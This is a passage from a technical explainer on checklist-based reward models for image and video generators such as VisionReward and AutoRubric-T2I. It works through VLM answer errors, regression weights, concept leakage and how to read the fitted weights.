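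In practice, two clips for the same prompt are alike in most respects, and questions on which they don't differ add only noise. Suppose A is better on ten of sixty equally weighted questions and equal to B on the other fifty. With the same 30% error rate, the chance that A scores higher falls to about 76%. A longer list therefore helps only if the extra questions pick up real differences often enough.

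A single VLM's errors are also unlikely to be independent, because all its answers come from the same network and the same frames. If the 24 frames miss the moment when a child's arm bends backwards, the VLM can wrongly answer all the questions about realistic movement, object shape and physics. The dependency rule that Pothiraj and colleagues use can also spread mistakes, since one wrong "no" about an object fails every question that depends on it.

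A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each pair of errors has correlation c, the random error in the average of n answers is

√(c + (1 − c)/n)

times as large as the random error in one answer. With independent errors (c = 0), sixty questions reduce it to 13%. With a modest correlation of 0.2, sixty questions reduce it only to 46%, and no number of questions can bring it below 45%.

Some shared errors do little harm. If a VLM answers "yes" slightly too often for every clip, the scores of both clips in a pair rise by about the same amount, and most of the error cancels when the scores are compared. The harmful errors depend on something that differs between the clips, such as their length or how polished they look.

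*WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a VLM judge that compared pairs of clips directly and picked the better one. The team also ranked the 11 video generators by human preference, counting Sora 2 twice, once for its 8-second clips and once for its 12-second clips. The judge put the two Sora 2 entries first and second, whereas people put them fifth and sixth. The team attributes this partly to the judge always receiving eight frames per clip. Eight frames from a long clip cover more events, which the judge often treated as better reasoning, but they can miss whether the motion is smooth. Adding more comparisons of the same kind would not correct this.

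The same team also ranked the generators by having Qwen3.5-27B answer several questions about each clip, viewed at four frames per second. A generator's score was the share of answers that matched the expected ones. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the human ranking, compared with a reported 0.80 for the direct judge, though the ranks printed in the paper give 0.76. A wide gap between the six best generators and the other five raises both correlations. A ranking that separated these two groups correctly but ordered each at random would average 0.75, which is only slightly below the direct judge's result but well below the result from the questions.

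This is encouraging for scoring with questions, but a generator's score averages the answers over many clips. A reward model has to score each clip from one set of answers, so it averages over fewer of them.

### Yes, probably yes, or a sentence first

VisionReward's formula counts each answer as either "yes" or "no". A VLM also assigns a probability to each possible answer, which a developer could use in the weighted sum instead. Lin and colleagues did this for a single question with VQAScore.

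Suppose the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for one clip and 0.95 for another. If its answers are rounded to yes or no, both clips get the same score on that question. If the probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, the rounded answers differ, and so the scores differ by the question's full weight. Using the probabilities directly would give differences of 0.40 and 0.02 of the weight, which seems much more sensible.

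Close calls like these are common when one generator makes several clips for the same prompt, and they are where judges do worst. The direct judge that Wu and colleagues tested matched people on 89.1% of pairs with a human score gap of more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale, but on only 47.5% of pairs with a gap of 0.5 or less. (The judge could also call a tie, so 47.5% isn't necessarily worse than chance.)

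Probabilities would also let a developer correct for balanced training. Say the VLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and that this would be accurate on a balanced set. If only 10% of real clips deserve a "yes", the corrected probability is

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14,

so the best hard answer is "no". After the system has reduced the answer to "yes", this correction is no longer possible.

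However, the correction only works if the VLM's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 0.6 are right about 60% of the time. A probability also measures the model's confidence rather than the clip's quality. A value of 0.55 for "Is it clear?" could mean that the clip is borderline, or that the scene is dark and the model is uncertain. Yes-or-no answers are easier to dispute than probabilities. Someone can look at an arm and say that "yes" is wrong, but it's hard to say whether 0.55 should have been 0.70.

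Another option is to let the VLM answer in its own words and then have the same VLM classify that answer as "yes" or "no". Pothiraj and colleagues adopted this method after noticing that the model often skipped its reasoning when they allowed only "yes" or "no". They say that it improves the answers and adds almost no delay, but they give no figures for the improvement.

Wu and colleagues go further and hide the expected answer from the model while it answers the question. Qwen3.5-27B answers from the video, with instructions to use only what is visible and not to guess. A language model then compares the answer with the expected one and marks it 1 or 0. This should reduce yes-bias, because a question such as "which way does the smoke move?" doesn't suggest its own answer the way "does the smoke rise?" does.

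A VLM can't recover something it missed in the frames by writing out its reasoning before it answers. In the tests by Pothiraj and colleagues, the written reasoning behind a wrong answer often contained the same mistake and confidently described actions that never happened in the clip.

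## How weights turn the answers into one score

After the VLM answers the checklist, each question needs a weight. VisionReward gets its weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting either-or outcomes, in this case which of two outputs people will choose. The VLM doesn't change during this step.

### Fitting the weights

Write the answers for output A as a list of numbers X_A, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and do the same for output B. Then subtract one list from the other:

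ΔX = X_A − X_B.

An entry of ΔX is 1 if only A got a "yes" on that question, −1 if only B did, and 0 if both got the same answer. Each score is a weighted sum of the answers, so the gap between the two scores is the same weighted sum of the differences, ΔX · w. The Bradley-Terry formula turns that gap into a prediction:

P(A preferred) = σ(ΔX · w).

End-to-end preference regression uses the same formula and loss, but it adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a network, while this method adjusts only about sixty weights. For each pair, y is 1 if people chose A and 0 if they chose B. The fit moves the weights a small step in the direction (y − P) ΔX.

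In the pizza example, the lively clip with the bent arm got yes, no, yes, and the stiller clip got no, yes, yes. The difference is (1, −1, 0), and with weights of 0.4, 1.1 and 0.7 the formula gives the lively clip a 33% chance of being preferred. If people chose it anyway, the prediction was 0.67 too low, so a step of size 0.1 raises the weight for dynamic motion from 0.4 to about 0.47 and lowers the weight for realism from 1.1 to about 1.03. The weight for smoothness stays at 0.7 because both clips passed that question.

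A fitted weight can also be converted into a probability. Completely realistic movement has a weight of 0.439 in VisionReward's video list. If two clips differ only in that one has completely realistic movement, the formula predicts that people will choose that clip 61% of the time.

### Why some weights come out negative

Xu and colleagues wrote their questions so that "yes" is always the better answer, but some of the fitted weights were negative. They attribute this to correlations between the answers. For example, a clip with refined details is usually also clear, so there are few pairs that show what clarity adds on its own.

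Suppose there are only two questions, about refined details and clarity, and two kinds of pairs. In 240 pairs, clip A passes both questions and clip B fails both, and people choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.0. In 60 other pairs, only A passes the details question and both clips get the same answer on clarity. People choose A in 82% of these pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 1.5, so the weight for details is 1.5. The two weights must add up to 1.0 to match the first group, so the weight for clarity is −0.5, even though people chose the clearer clip in 73% of the pairs that differed in clarity. With only 60 pairs, the 82% is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the negative weight could easily be due to chance.

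Users would find it hard to accept a score that falls when a clip becomes clearer, and a generator trained on that score would be rewarded for blurring its output. VisionReward therefore sets any negative weight to zero after each update, and repeats the two steps until the weights stop changing, so the other weights can adjust. If the −0.5 were simply removed and the other weight left at 1.5, the formula would predict 82% for the first group, where the real figure is 73%. When the fit continues with clarity held at zero, the weight for details falls to about 1.1, which fits the two groups together as well as one weight can.

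In the published lists, 27 of the 55 image questions that can earn points and 35 of the 64 video questions have a weight of zero. Someone who only wants the score could skip these, which would more than halve the number of questions the VLM has to answer about a video.

Some weights are zero for reasons other than correlated answers. Xu and colleagues say that "yes" answers go with higher human preference, but their tables show slightly negative correlations for seven image questions and for all eight video questions about the amount of motion. For most of these questions, setting the weight to zero imposes the designers' view that more motion is never a fault. Overlap between questions can also raise a weight. "Is the camera motion highly dynamic?" has a correlation of −0.054 with preference but a weight of +0.112, which the masking does not correct.

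### Graded questions become steps

Weights that can't be negative suit graded questions well, because a step up the scale can then never lower the score. The clearest example is how VisionReward scores a clip's match with its prompt. Four questions divide the scale into five levels:

| Share of requirements met | All? (0.954) | Most? (0.252) | Some? (0.000) | Not a complete failure? (1.142) | Points |
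|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | yes | yes | yes | 2.348 |
| 80–100% | no | yes | yes | yes | 1.394 |
| 60–80% | no | no | yes | yes | 1.142 |
| 40–60% | no | no | no | yes | 1.142 |
| 0–40% | no | no | no | no | 0 |

The first and last steps add the most to the score. A clip gains 1.142 points for not failing completely and another 0.954 for getting the last requirements right, while moving from the 40–60% level to the 60–80% level adds nothing. If the same total were split equally across the four steps, each would be worth about 0.59 points.

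The weights are distributed differently for other properties. For realism of movement, a clip earns points only if its movement is completely realistic, so a clip that has no obvious problems but isn't completely realistic scores the same as one with many problems. For compliance with physics, only the lowest step has a weight, so a clip earns 0.394 points for belonging to the physical world and nothing more for complying fully.

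These steps let a weaker match with the prompt compete with better picture quality. Suppose clip A meets every requirement, which earns 2.348 points. Clip B meets only most of them, which earns 1.394, but it gets a "yes" on three questions that A fails:

| Answer | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prompt | 2.348 | 1.394 |
| Movement completely realistic | 0 | 0.439 |
| Details very refined | 0 | 0.429 |
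| Image quality very stable | 0 | 0.269 |
| Total | 2.348 | 2.531 |

If all the other answers are equal, B leads by 0.183, and the formula predicts that about 55% of people will choose it. If B's movement were not completely realistic, A would lead by 0.256. The order therefore depends on a single answer, which the VLM gets right 66.8% of the time.

The 55% is calculated with "no" counted as 0. With the original −1, the gap is 0.366 and the prediction 59%. The official page for the released model, zai-org's *VisionReward-Video*, links to the code on GitHub but doesn't specify whether the model uses 0 or −1. The published results suggest −1, at least for images. Xu and colleagues report an average score of −0.008 for "safety and emotion" on pictures from the generator SDXL, and a sum of zeros and positive weights can't be negative. Reading the gaps as probabilities requires knowing which value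 for "no" was used to fit the weights.

### How many comparisons the weights need

For images, Xu and colleagues fitted the weights on 44,000 preference pairs, 24,000 from HPDv2 and 20,000 from ImageRewardDB. They then repeated the fit on smaller samples and measured preference accuracy on the HPDv2 test set. Preference accuracy is the share of pairs on which the model picks the output people preferred.

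| Pairs used to fit the weights | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 76.5 |
| 200 | 77.6 |
| 500 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 80.6 |
| 2,000 | 80.9 |
| 4,000 | 81.3 |
| 8,000 | 81.2 |
| 16,000 | 81.3 |

Accuracy stops rising at about 4,000 pairs, and 500 are enough to come within a point of the best result. More pairs can't help much because the remaining mistakes come from wrong answers, missing questions and the simplicity of a weighted sum. These figures cover only the data used to set the weights. Teaching the VLM to answer the questions took far more labels.

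The video weights come from 1,795 pairs. The image results suggest that this is nearly enough, although the VLM answers many of the video questions less reliably, and noisy answers require more pairs. It is probably enough for a fairly accurate total score, because errors in several weights can cancel, but less clearly enough to estimate each weight. If two clips get different answers to a question in a fifth of the pairs, only about 360 pairs help estimate its weight, and the standard error is at least 2/√360, or about 0.11 (half that if a "no" counts as −1). Either way, weights such as the 0.025 for a composition without obvious flaws are too small to distinguish from zero.

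### Learning the criteria as well as the weights

VisionReward's regression can drop questions that people wrote, but it can't add new ones. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose the criteria and used regression to choose which to keep. Their method doesn't train a VLM, and it starts from only 256 preference pairs, drawn from either Pick-a-Pic or HPDv3, the dataset used to train the reward model HPSv3.

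To choose the 256 pairs, the team groups the prompts by topic for variety and uses an existing reward model to find pairs with a clear winner. Gemini 3 Flash then receives each prompt, its two images and the human preference, and generates an explanation for that preference. From these explanations it extracts general rules, such as that an image should include every object requested in the prompt, and merges the duplicates.

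Next, a second VLM, usually Qwen3-VL-8B, checks every image against every rule. The score for each rule is the VLM's probability of answering "yes". If a rule mentions something the prompt didn't ask for, the VLM is supposed to answer "yes". A rule about lettering then has no effect on a pair of landscapes, because both images pass it.

The regression is like VisionReward's with one addition, an l1 penalty. Let m_i be the lead that the current weights give to the preferred image in pair i. The fit minimizes

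Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + λ Σ |w_j|.

The first sum is the usual loss, and the second adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight. A rule gets a weight only if it reduces the loss faster than the penalty grows. The team sets λ to 1. When all the weights are zero, raising one slightly reduces the loss by half the rule's total lead for the preferred images, for each unit of weight added. A rule can therefore get a weight only if its "yes" probabilities favor those images by more than 2 in total, or about 0.008 per pair. This threshold is low, but it rises as other rules get weights, because pairs that the model already ranks confidently add less to the reduction in loss. A rule that repeats an earlier one mostly helps on those pairs, so its weight tends to stay at zero.

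After each fit, the method keeps up to 20 rules with the largest positive weights and looks for pairs that they rank wrongly. It selects 16 of these, including pairs ranked wrongly by a small margin, pairs ranked wrongly by a large margin and, in later rounds, pairs in which both images score high. Gemini receives each failure with the current rules, identifies what is missing from them, and writes new ones. The method adds these to the old rules and runs the regression again. It drops any pair that has come up more than four times, because the human label may be wrong. After ten rounds, the team uses the set of rules that did best on separate validation pairs. The process takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

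The resulting lists are less tidy than VisionReward's. One list learned from HPDv3 has separate rules about high-resolution images, with weights of 1.05 and 0.84, so the penalty didn't remove all the repetition. In a list learned from Pick-a-Pic, one rule (weight 0.57) puts a location's atmosphere ahead of "literal adherence to object material", and the next (weight 0.56) penalizes replacing a requested material. If a prompt asks for a glass castle, an image of a stone castle with the right atmosphere could pass the first rule and fail the second.

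### How well the learned rules predict preferences

Kao and colleagues tested the rules on the 1,000 expert-labeled text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2 and on the official test sets of Pick-a-Pic and HPDv3. The table compares them with three end-to-end reward models and with VLMs that looked at both images and chose one. UnifiedReward and HPSv3 are both fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

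| Model | RewardBench 2 | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 57.4 | 63.8 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 59.4 | 67.3 | 74.0 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, choosing directly | 59.4 | 62.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rules from Pick-a-Pic | 62.4 | 63.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, rules from HPDv3 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, choosing directly | 70.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
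| Gemini 3 Flash, rules from Pick-a-Pic | 71.4 | 70.3 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, rules from HPDv3 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 70.0 |

On RewardBench 2, where none of the reward models had trained on the data, Qwen with rules beat all three end-to-end models. On HPDv3, HPSv3 was ten points better than Qwen with rules and four points better than Gemini with rules. One would expect this if HPSv3 had learned a lot about the people and pictures in its own collection, and some of that doesn't carry over to other pictures.

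The lead on RewardBench 2 is small, though. Chance could produce a difference of about three points on 1,000 pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B is also a newer VLM than the one underneath HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, and it matched HPSv3 without any rules. For Gemini, the rules added at most 0.6 points over choosing directly, although they let it score each image separately, which is more convenient for training.

The paper also compares the 62.5% with the 26.5% that Qwen3-VL-8B gets when it scores each image separately without rules. Most of that difference comes from ties, because the VLM often gives both images the same score, which counts as a failure. If a tie counts as half a success, its result is 58.0%.

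The claim that the method needs less than 0.01% of the usual preference data is also too strong. The method uses 256 pairs, which is still very few, but the paper's own figures for older reward models are 137,000 to 798,000 pairs, so the share is between 0.03% and 0.19%. The 256 don't include the validation pairs or any data used to train the reward model that helped select them.

### Training a generator on the learned rules

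Kao and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the weighted rules as the reward, using Flow-GRPO for reinforcement learning and Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. They compared this with training on HPSv3, PickScore, and AutoRule, a text-generation method that also extracts rules from a model's explanations but weights them all equally. The two benchmarks, TIIF and UniGenBench++, measure how well images follow short and long prompts.

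| Reward | TIIF, short | TIIF, long | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.3 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 64.0 |
| HPSv3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| AutoRule, from HPDv3 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPDv3 | 71.6 | 67.9 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| PickScore | 68.3 | 66.1 | 61.0 | 64.4 |
| AutoRule, from Pick-a-Pic | 68.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 65.8 |
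| AutoRubric-T2I, from Pick-a-Pic | 70.8 | 69.0 | 62.4 | 67.7 |

The learned rules gave the best result in every column, and training on HPSv3 made the generator worse on UniGenBench++. Their lead over AutoRule ranges from 0.4 to 3.7 points, and the smaller differences could disappear in a second training run. Both benchmarks also test qualities that many of the rules explicitly require, which gives the rules an advantage over models of general appeal.

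Human judgments were less closely tied to the rules. Thirty graduate students each saw 20 prompts with four images per prompt, one from the original generator and one from each kind of training, and picked the best image for each prompt. They chose the AutoRubric-T2I image 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The stated margin of error, about four points, is calculated as if all 600 choices were independent. That is optimistic with only 20 prompts, but the preference is large enough that it would still be above chance with a wider margin.

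With 20 rules, the judge runs 20 times for each image, and the team estimates that this takes about 20 times as much computation per image as a VLM that returns one score. In reinforcement learning, 10,000 prompts with four images each take 800,000 runs.

### Equal weights and assigned weights

Equal weights need no preference data and have no estimation error, which makes them hard to beat when data are scarce. AutoRule uses them, and so does RubricRL, which writes a checklist for each prompt. Kao and colleagues measured what learning adds by starting from AutoRule and introducing their changes one at a time, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge:

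| Version | Rules from HPDv3 | Rules from Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRule, equal weights | 59.1 | 56.4 |
| Learned weights, negative ones allowed | 59.2 | 56.8 |
| Learned weights, positive only | 60.1 | 58.2 |
| New rules from random pairs | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| New rules from failures | 61.3 | 61.0 |
| More varied starting pairs | 62.5 | 62.4 |

(The figures are preference accuracy on RewardBench 2, in percent.)

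Selecting and weighting the rules added one to two points, and finding better rules added roughly another two to four. Each gain is small enough to be noise on its own, but the order is the same for both sources of data. If that order holds up, a developer with limited time should work on the questions before the weights.

Learned weights helped very little until the team ruled out negative ones. The team attributes this to negative weights making the rules hard to interpret, but that alone can't lower accuracy. A simpler explanation is that 256 pairs are too few to estimate the weights well. The designers know the sign of each weight in advance, and enforcing it removes many of the worst errors, as in the clarity example.

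Unlike equal weighting, regression needs many preference pairs in which the same question was asked to learn that question's weight. That works for a fixed list, but a question written for one prompt, such as whether the grabber releases the ball, may never appear again. For such questions, a developer could at most learn a weight for each type, such as one for objects and one for physics.

A language model could instead assign the weights when it writes the questions, for example three points for the main subject and one for a background detail. This needs no preference data and works for new questions. But the points would reflect the language model's estimate of what people value, and their scale would be arbitrary, so a score gap of 1 would no longer mean a 73% chance of being preferred. A developer could check the estimate by fitting one weight for the three-point questions and another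 for the one-point questions, which takes only a few hundred preference pairs.

Gemini wrote priorities of this kind into some of its rules. Under one of them, a failure in "subject identity" is a worse error than a failure in framing. This would make sense as a weight but not as a yes-or-no question about one image, because the VLM has to judge whether the image satisfies a statement about how serious errors are. The rule still got a weight of 0.36.

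### Weights that depend on the prompt

Kao and colleagues warn that their weights fit the preferences in the dataset used to learn them, and that each rule's importance may shift for other kinds of prompts, such as those that ask for a lot of lettering or a strong style. Their results show this to a mild degree. With Qwen, the rules from HPDv3 did 2.4 points better than the rules from Pick-a-Pic on HPDv3, but 1.5 points worse on Pick-a-Pic. They suggest keeping the rules and refitting the weights on a small sample of the new kind of prompt, or learning weights that depend on the prompt, but tested neither.

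With prompt-dependent weights, the score is still a sum, but w_i becomes w_i(prompt). Correct hands could be worth 1.5 points for "a pianist's hands" and 0.1 for "a crowded stadium". The reward model RubricRM sets its weights this way. This makes the model harder to audit, because there is no single table of weights to read and someone has to check whether the weights are sensible for prompts that nobody has looked at.

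A fixed weight can sometimes have the same effect if the question includes the condition. One rule from Pick-a-Pic, with a weight of 1.70, begins "When depicting glass sculptures" and requires features such as refraction. If the VLM answers "yes" whenever the prompt doesn't involve glass, the rule can make a 1.70-point difference only between images of glass sculptures.

But this rule probably doesn't work that way. For the l1 penalty to allow a weight of 1.70, about seven glass-sculpture pairs would have to support the rule, unless other rules were ranking those pairs wrongly. Seven is a lot among 256 pairs chosen for variety. More likely, the VLM's "yes" probability also varies between images with no glass, and the rule partly measures something else, such as how well the image shows light and texture.

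### Faults that matter only sometimes

Some preferences don't fit any fixed set of weights, however much data there is. For example, a checklist for the prompt "a woman on a beach" might ask whether the face is correct and whether the colors are beautiful, but people might care about errors in her face only when it is close enough to see.

| Pair | First image | Second image | People choose |
|---|---|---|---|
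| Woman far away | face wrong, colors beautiful | face correct, colors dull | first |
| Woman close up | face wrong, colors beautiful | face correct, colors dull | second |

The weight for colors must be greater than the weight for the face to rank the first pair correctly, but smaller to rank the second correctly, so any fixed weights get at least one pair wrong. Asking whether the woman is close up doesn't help, because both images in a pair get the same answer and it cancels. Prompt-dependent weights don't help either, because both pairs have the same prompt and the generator chose the distance.

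The reason is that in a weighted sum, changing one answer always moves the score by the same amount, whatever the other answers are. The score needs a term that depends on two answers together, such as

w × (close up) × (face correct),

which adds points for a correct face only in a close-up. VisionReward's presence questions act as conditions of this kind, but the designers chose them by hand and the regression didn't discover them.

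Finding such conditions by regression would take a lot of data. The 64 video questions form 2,016 pairs, more than the 1,795 human comparisons used to fit the existing weights. The l1 penalty could discard most of the pairs, but with so many candidates, some would get a weight by chance. A small neural network that takes the answers as input could also learn conditions, but each answer would no longer be worth a fixed number of points.

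The simplest solution is to write the condition into a question, such as "Does the image avoid visible errors in a face that is close up?" The sum then needs only one weight for that question. But the VLM has to judge both the distance and the face, and a reader who sees a wrong answer can't tell which of the two it misjudged.

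## What the questions and weights explain, and what they do not

Xu and colleagues describe VisionReward as interpretable, a word that can cover three different claims:

- anyone can recompute the score from the answers
- each answer means what its question says
- each weight shows how much people care about the property in the question

A score's breakdown by question can be misleading even though the answers add up to the score. If a VLM mistakes sharp clips for steady ones, some of the points listed under stability are really points for sharpness.

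### Checking the sum

The first claim holds by construction, since VisionReward's score is just the weighted sum of its answers.

Some reward models, such as VideoScore2 and DeScore, write a rationale for each score, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the rationale produced that score. To find out whether a sentence about blurry hands lowered the score, someone would have to remove the sentence and run the model again. The rationale may well be accurate, and it can mention faults that no checklist covers.

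The weighted sum shows how the answers produce the score, but VisionReward doesn't explain the answers themselves, such as why a clip failed the question about realistic movement. A user can still check most of the 64 answers against the clip.

### Concepts between the picture and the prediction

VisionReward has the structure of a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts a set of properties chosen by people, called concepts, and then makes its final prediction from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. One of the paper's models estimates ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs, from a knee x-ray and uses them to grade arthritis. Another predicts 112 attributes, such as wing color, from a photo of a bird and uses them to pick one of 200 species.

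They trained these models in three ways. In independent training, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the concepts the first stage predicts, including mistakes. In joint training, both stages learn together, so an error in predicting the species can change how the network predicts wing color.

For birds, the species error was 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary end-to-end network. Joint training closed about two thirds of the gap between the sequential model and the end-to-end network. The attribute error hardly changed, at 3.1% for joint training and 3.4% for the other two. If joint training had changed what the attributes stood for, a reader could not have told from their accuracy.

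VisionReward trains the VLM first, then uses regression to fit the weights to its answers. Human preferences never change the VLM, so they can't make it answer something other than the question asked. Kao and colleagues also leave the VLM unchanged in AutoRubric-T2I, but they keep the rules whose "yes" probabilities best predict preferences. A rule can therefore be kept because the VLM's answer reflects something people like other than what the rule describes. The heavily weighted rule about glass sculptures may be an example.

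### Accurate answers can carry something else

Researchers call it leakage when a predicted concept contains information that the true concept doesn't. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds, information about the final task and information about other concepts. Both definitions use mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true answer to question i, Ĉ_i the model's answer, and Y the thing to predict, here human preference. Information about the task has leaked if

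I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),

and information about another concept j has leaked if

I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).

Suppose half of all clips are stable, half are sharp, and the two properties are unrelated. A VLM is asked whether each clip is stable. It answers correctly except that it says "yes" for a fifth of the sharp but unstable clips and "no" for a fifth of the stable but blurry ones. Its accuracy is 90%, but it says "yes" for 60% of the sharp clips and only 40% of the blurry ones. Its answers about stability therefore help predict sharpness, although the correct answers would not.

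The bird data show how training labels can encourage this. The original attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including any whose wings were hidden. A network can then get the label right by recognizing a crow from its beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced trained models' predictions back to parts of the image and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

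It's unclear whether yes-or-no answers reduce leakage. They leave less room for extra information than probabilities do, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding to yes or no as a makeshift way to limit that information. But *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which yes-or-no concepts leaked significantly more than graded ones. VisionReward's rounded answers may therefore still leak.

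*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a way to measure leakage. The method starts with the concepts least relevant to the task and trains two simple classifiers, one on the true concepts and one on the predicted ones. If the predicted concepts work better, they must contain information beyond the concepts themselves. To apply this to VisionReward, annotators would have to answer the checklist for the clips in the preference pairs. Leakage would show up if the VLM's answers to the least relevant questions predicted people's choices better than the annotators' answers did.

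### An answer that is usually wrong but still useful

VisionReward answers "Is the image quality very stable?" correctly only 43.1% of the time, yet the question has the sixth-largest weight on the video list (0.269) and the seventh-highest correlation with human preference (0.313).

The VLM may be too lenient. If 20% of the test clips are very stable, and the VLM says "yes" for those and wrongly says "yes" for another 57%, its accuracy is 43%. Its answers would still be about stability, but "yes" would mean something closer to "not unstable" than to "very stable".

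The VLM may also answer "yes" to the stability question when a clip looks good in other ways. All four questions about clarity have a weight of zero, although their correlations with preference range from 0.23 to 0.29, so the stability answer may be adding some of the points for clarity. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, and both could be. Either way, a user who sees "very stable: yes, +0.269" can trust that 0.269 was added to the score but shouldn't assume that the clip is very stable.

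### Correcting a wrong answer

If each answer represents what its question asks about, correcting a wrong answer should usually improve the prediction. Koh and colleagues call this correction an intervention. They simulated it by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded labels, and prediction accuracy rose substantially. They warn that interventions may not give meaningful results when concept accuracy is low.

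The video scores of Pothiraj and colleagues also improved a great deal when people answered the questions instead of the VLM. But Pothiraj and colleagues weight all their questions equally, whereas VisionReward's weights were fitted to the VLM's answers, including its recurring mistakes.

Correcting a single answer in VisionReward is risky. Suppose a clip is sharp but slightly unsteady, and the VLM answers "yes" when asked whether it is very stable. A reviewer changes the answer to "no", and the score falls by 0.269. If that answer was the main way sharpness raised the score, the answers are now more accurate but the score may predict preference less well. It is safer to correct many answers and then refit the weights.

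Changing an answer can affect the score differently from changing the clip. Koh and colleagues stress that their interventions show how the model would respond, not what would happen in the world. If a developer regenerates a clip to make its movement realistic, the lighting and shapes may change too, so the score may not rise by exactly the weight of the question about realism.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is useful. Lists of concepts are rarely complete, and a model limited to the listed concepts will miss whatever they leave out. For example, a model can't reliably recognize reptiles if no concept covers scales. He calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly to corrections, and he proposes training models to perform well when all their concepts are corrected.

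The argument applies to reward models, whose checklists are never complete. None of VisionReward's video questions covers badly drawn hands. If its answer about refined details in a clip also reflects the hands, the score may be more accurate, but someone who wants to know what is wrong with the clip will read that the details are rough and may never look at the hands. This hardly matters for choosing the best of several clips, but it does matter for deciding what to fix.

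### Reading the video weights

Adding up the weights within each dimension shows where a clip can earn points:

| Dimension | Questions with a weight above zero | Points available | Share of all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 of 4 | 2.348 | 37% |
| Fidelity | 6 of 9 | 1.207 | 19% |
| Preservation | 5 of 7 | 0.864 | 14% |
| Quality | 7 of 14 | 0.819 | 13% |
| Stability | 3 of 12 | 0.421 | 7% |
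| Physics | 1 of 4 | 0.394 | 6% |
| Dynamic | 2 of 8 | 0.164 | 3% |
| Composition | 2 of 2 | 0.060 | 1% |
| Safety | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0% |

The table describes the reward model exactly. Matching the prompt affects a clip's score most, and harmful content does not lower it.

The weights are a much less reliable guide to what people care about. Lighting accounts for 0.787 of the 0.819 points for quality and clarity for none, but viewers probably do mind blur. The clarity questions overlap with others, so the regression can predict a dislike of blurry clips without them.

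A weight also depends on how well the VLM answers the question. Answers to the question about full compliance with the laws of physics correlate slightly more with preference than answers to the one about belonging to the physical world (0.254 against 0.231), but only the second question has a weight. The VLM answers the second question correctly 86.6% of the time, against 36.6% for the first. If the VLM answered more accurately, the weights might change even if people's preferences stayed the same.

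A question's weight doesn't show how often the question matters. On the image list, "Is the image not empty?" has a weight of 0.583 and "Is the image not monotonous?" has 0.211. If the answers to the first question differ in 5% of image pairs and the answers to the second differ in 30%, the first question changes the gap between the two scores by 0.029 points, averaged over all pairs, and the second changes it by 0.063.

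### What a weight of zero can mean

A zero is the easiest weight to misread, because it looks like indifference. It can arise in at least four ways:

| Reason for the zero | Possible example on the video list | Correlation with preference |
|---|---|---|
| People don't care about the property | none that the published figures can establish | near zero |
| Other answers already carry the information | the four clarity questions | 0.226 to 0.290 |
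| The fitted weight was negative, so the method set it to zero | the four questions about object motion | −0.079 to −0.009 |
| The answers hardly vary | the four safety questions | 0.000 |

For safety, the most likely reason is lack of variation. If both clips in every pair get "yes", the difference between their answers is always zero, and the regression can't estimate a weight for the question. The image list supports this explanation, because its safety answers have correlations of 0.09 to 0.12 with preference, and two of the four questions have small positive weights. People do seem to prefer safer pictures when the two in a pair differ in safety. The video weights don't protect against harmful content, so a developer who needs that protection has to add a separate check.

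The object-motion figures are harder to interpret. If Xu and colleagues calculated the correlations on their 1,795 video pairs, chance could easily produce values of up to about 0.05 in either direction. Only "highly dynamic", at −0.079, falls clearly outside that range. People may have preferred calmer clips, or they may have disliked the distortions that generators of the time produced when things moved. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by comparing lively and calm clips that are equally free of distortion.

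Setting negative weights to zero also hides the difference between a mild dislike and no effect. Publishing the original weights with margins of error would help. So would refitting the model without the questions that overlap with the one being examined. If the clarity questions gained weight after the stability and detail questions were removed, that would show that their zeros came from redundancy.

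### Floating islands

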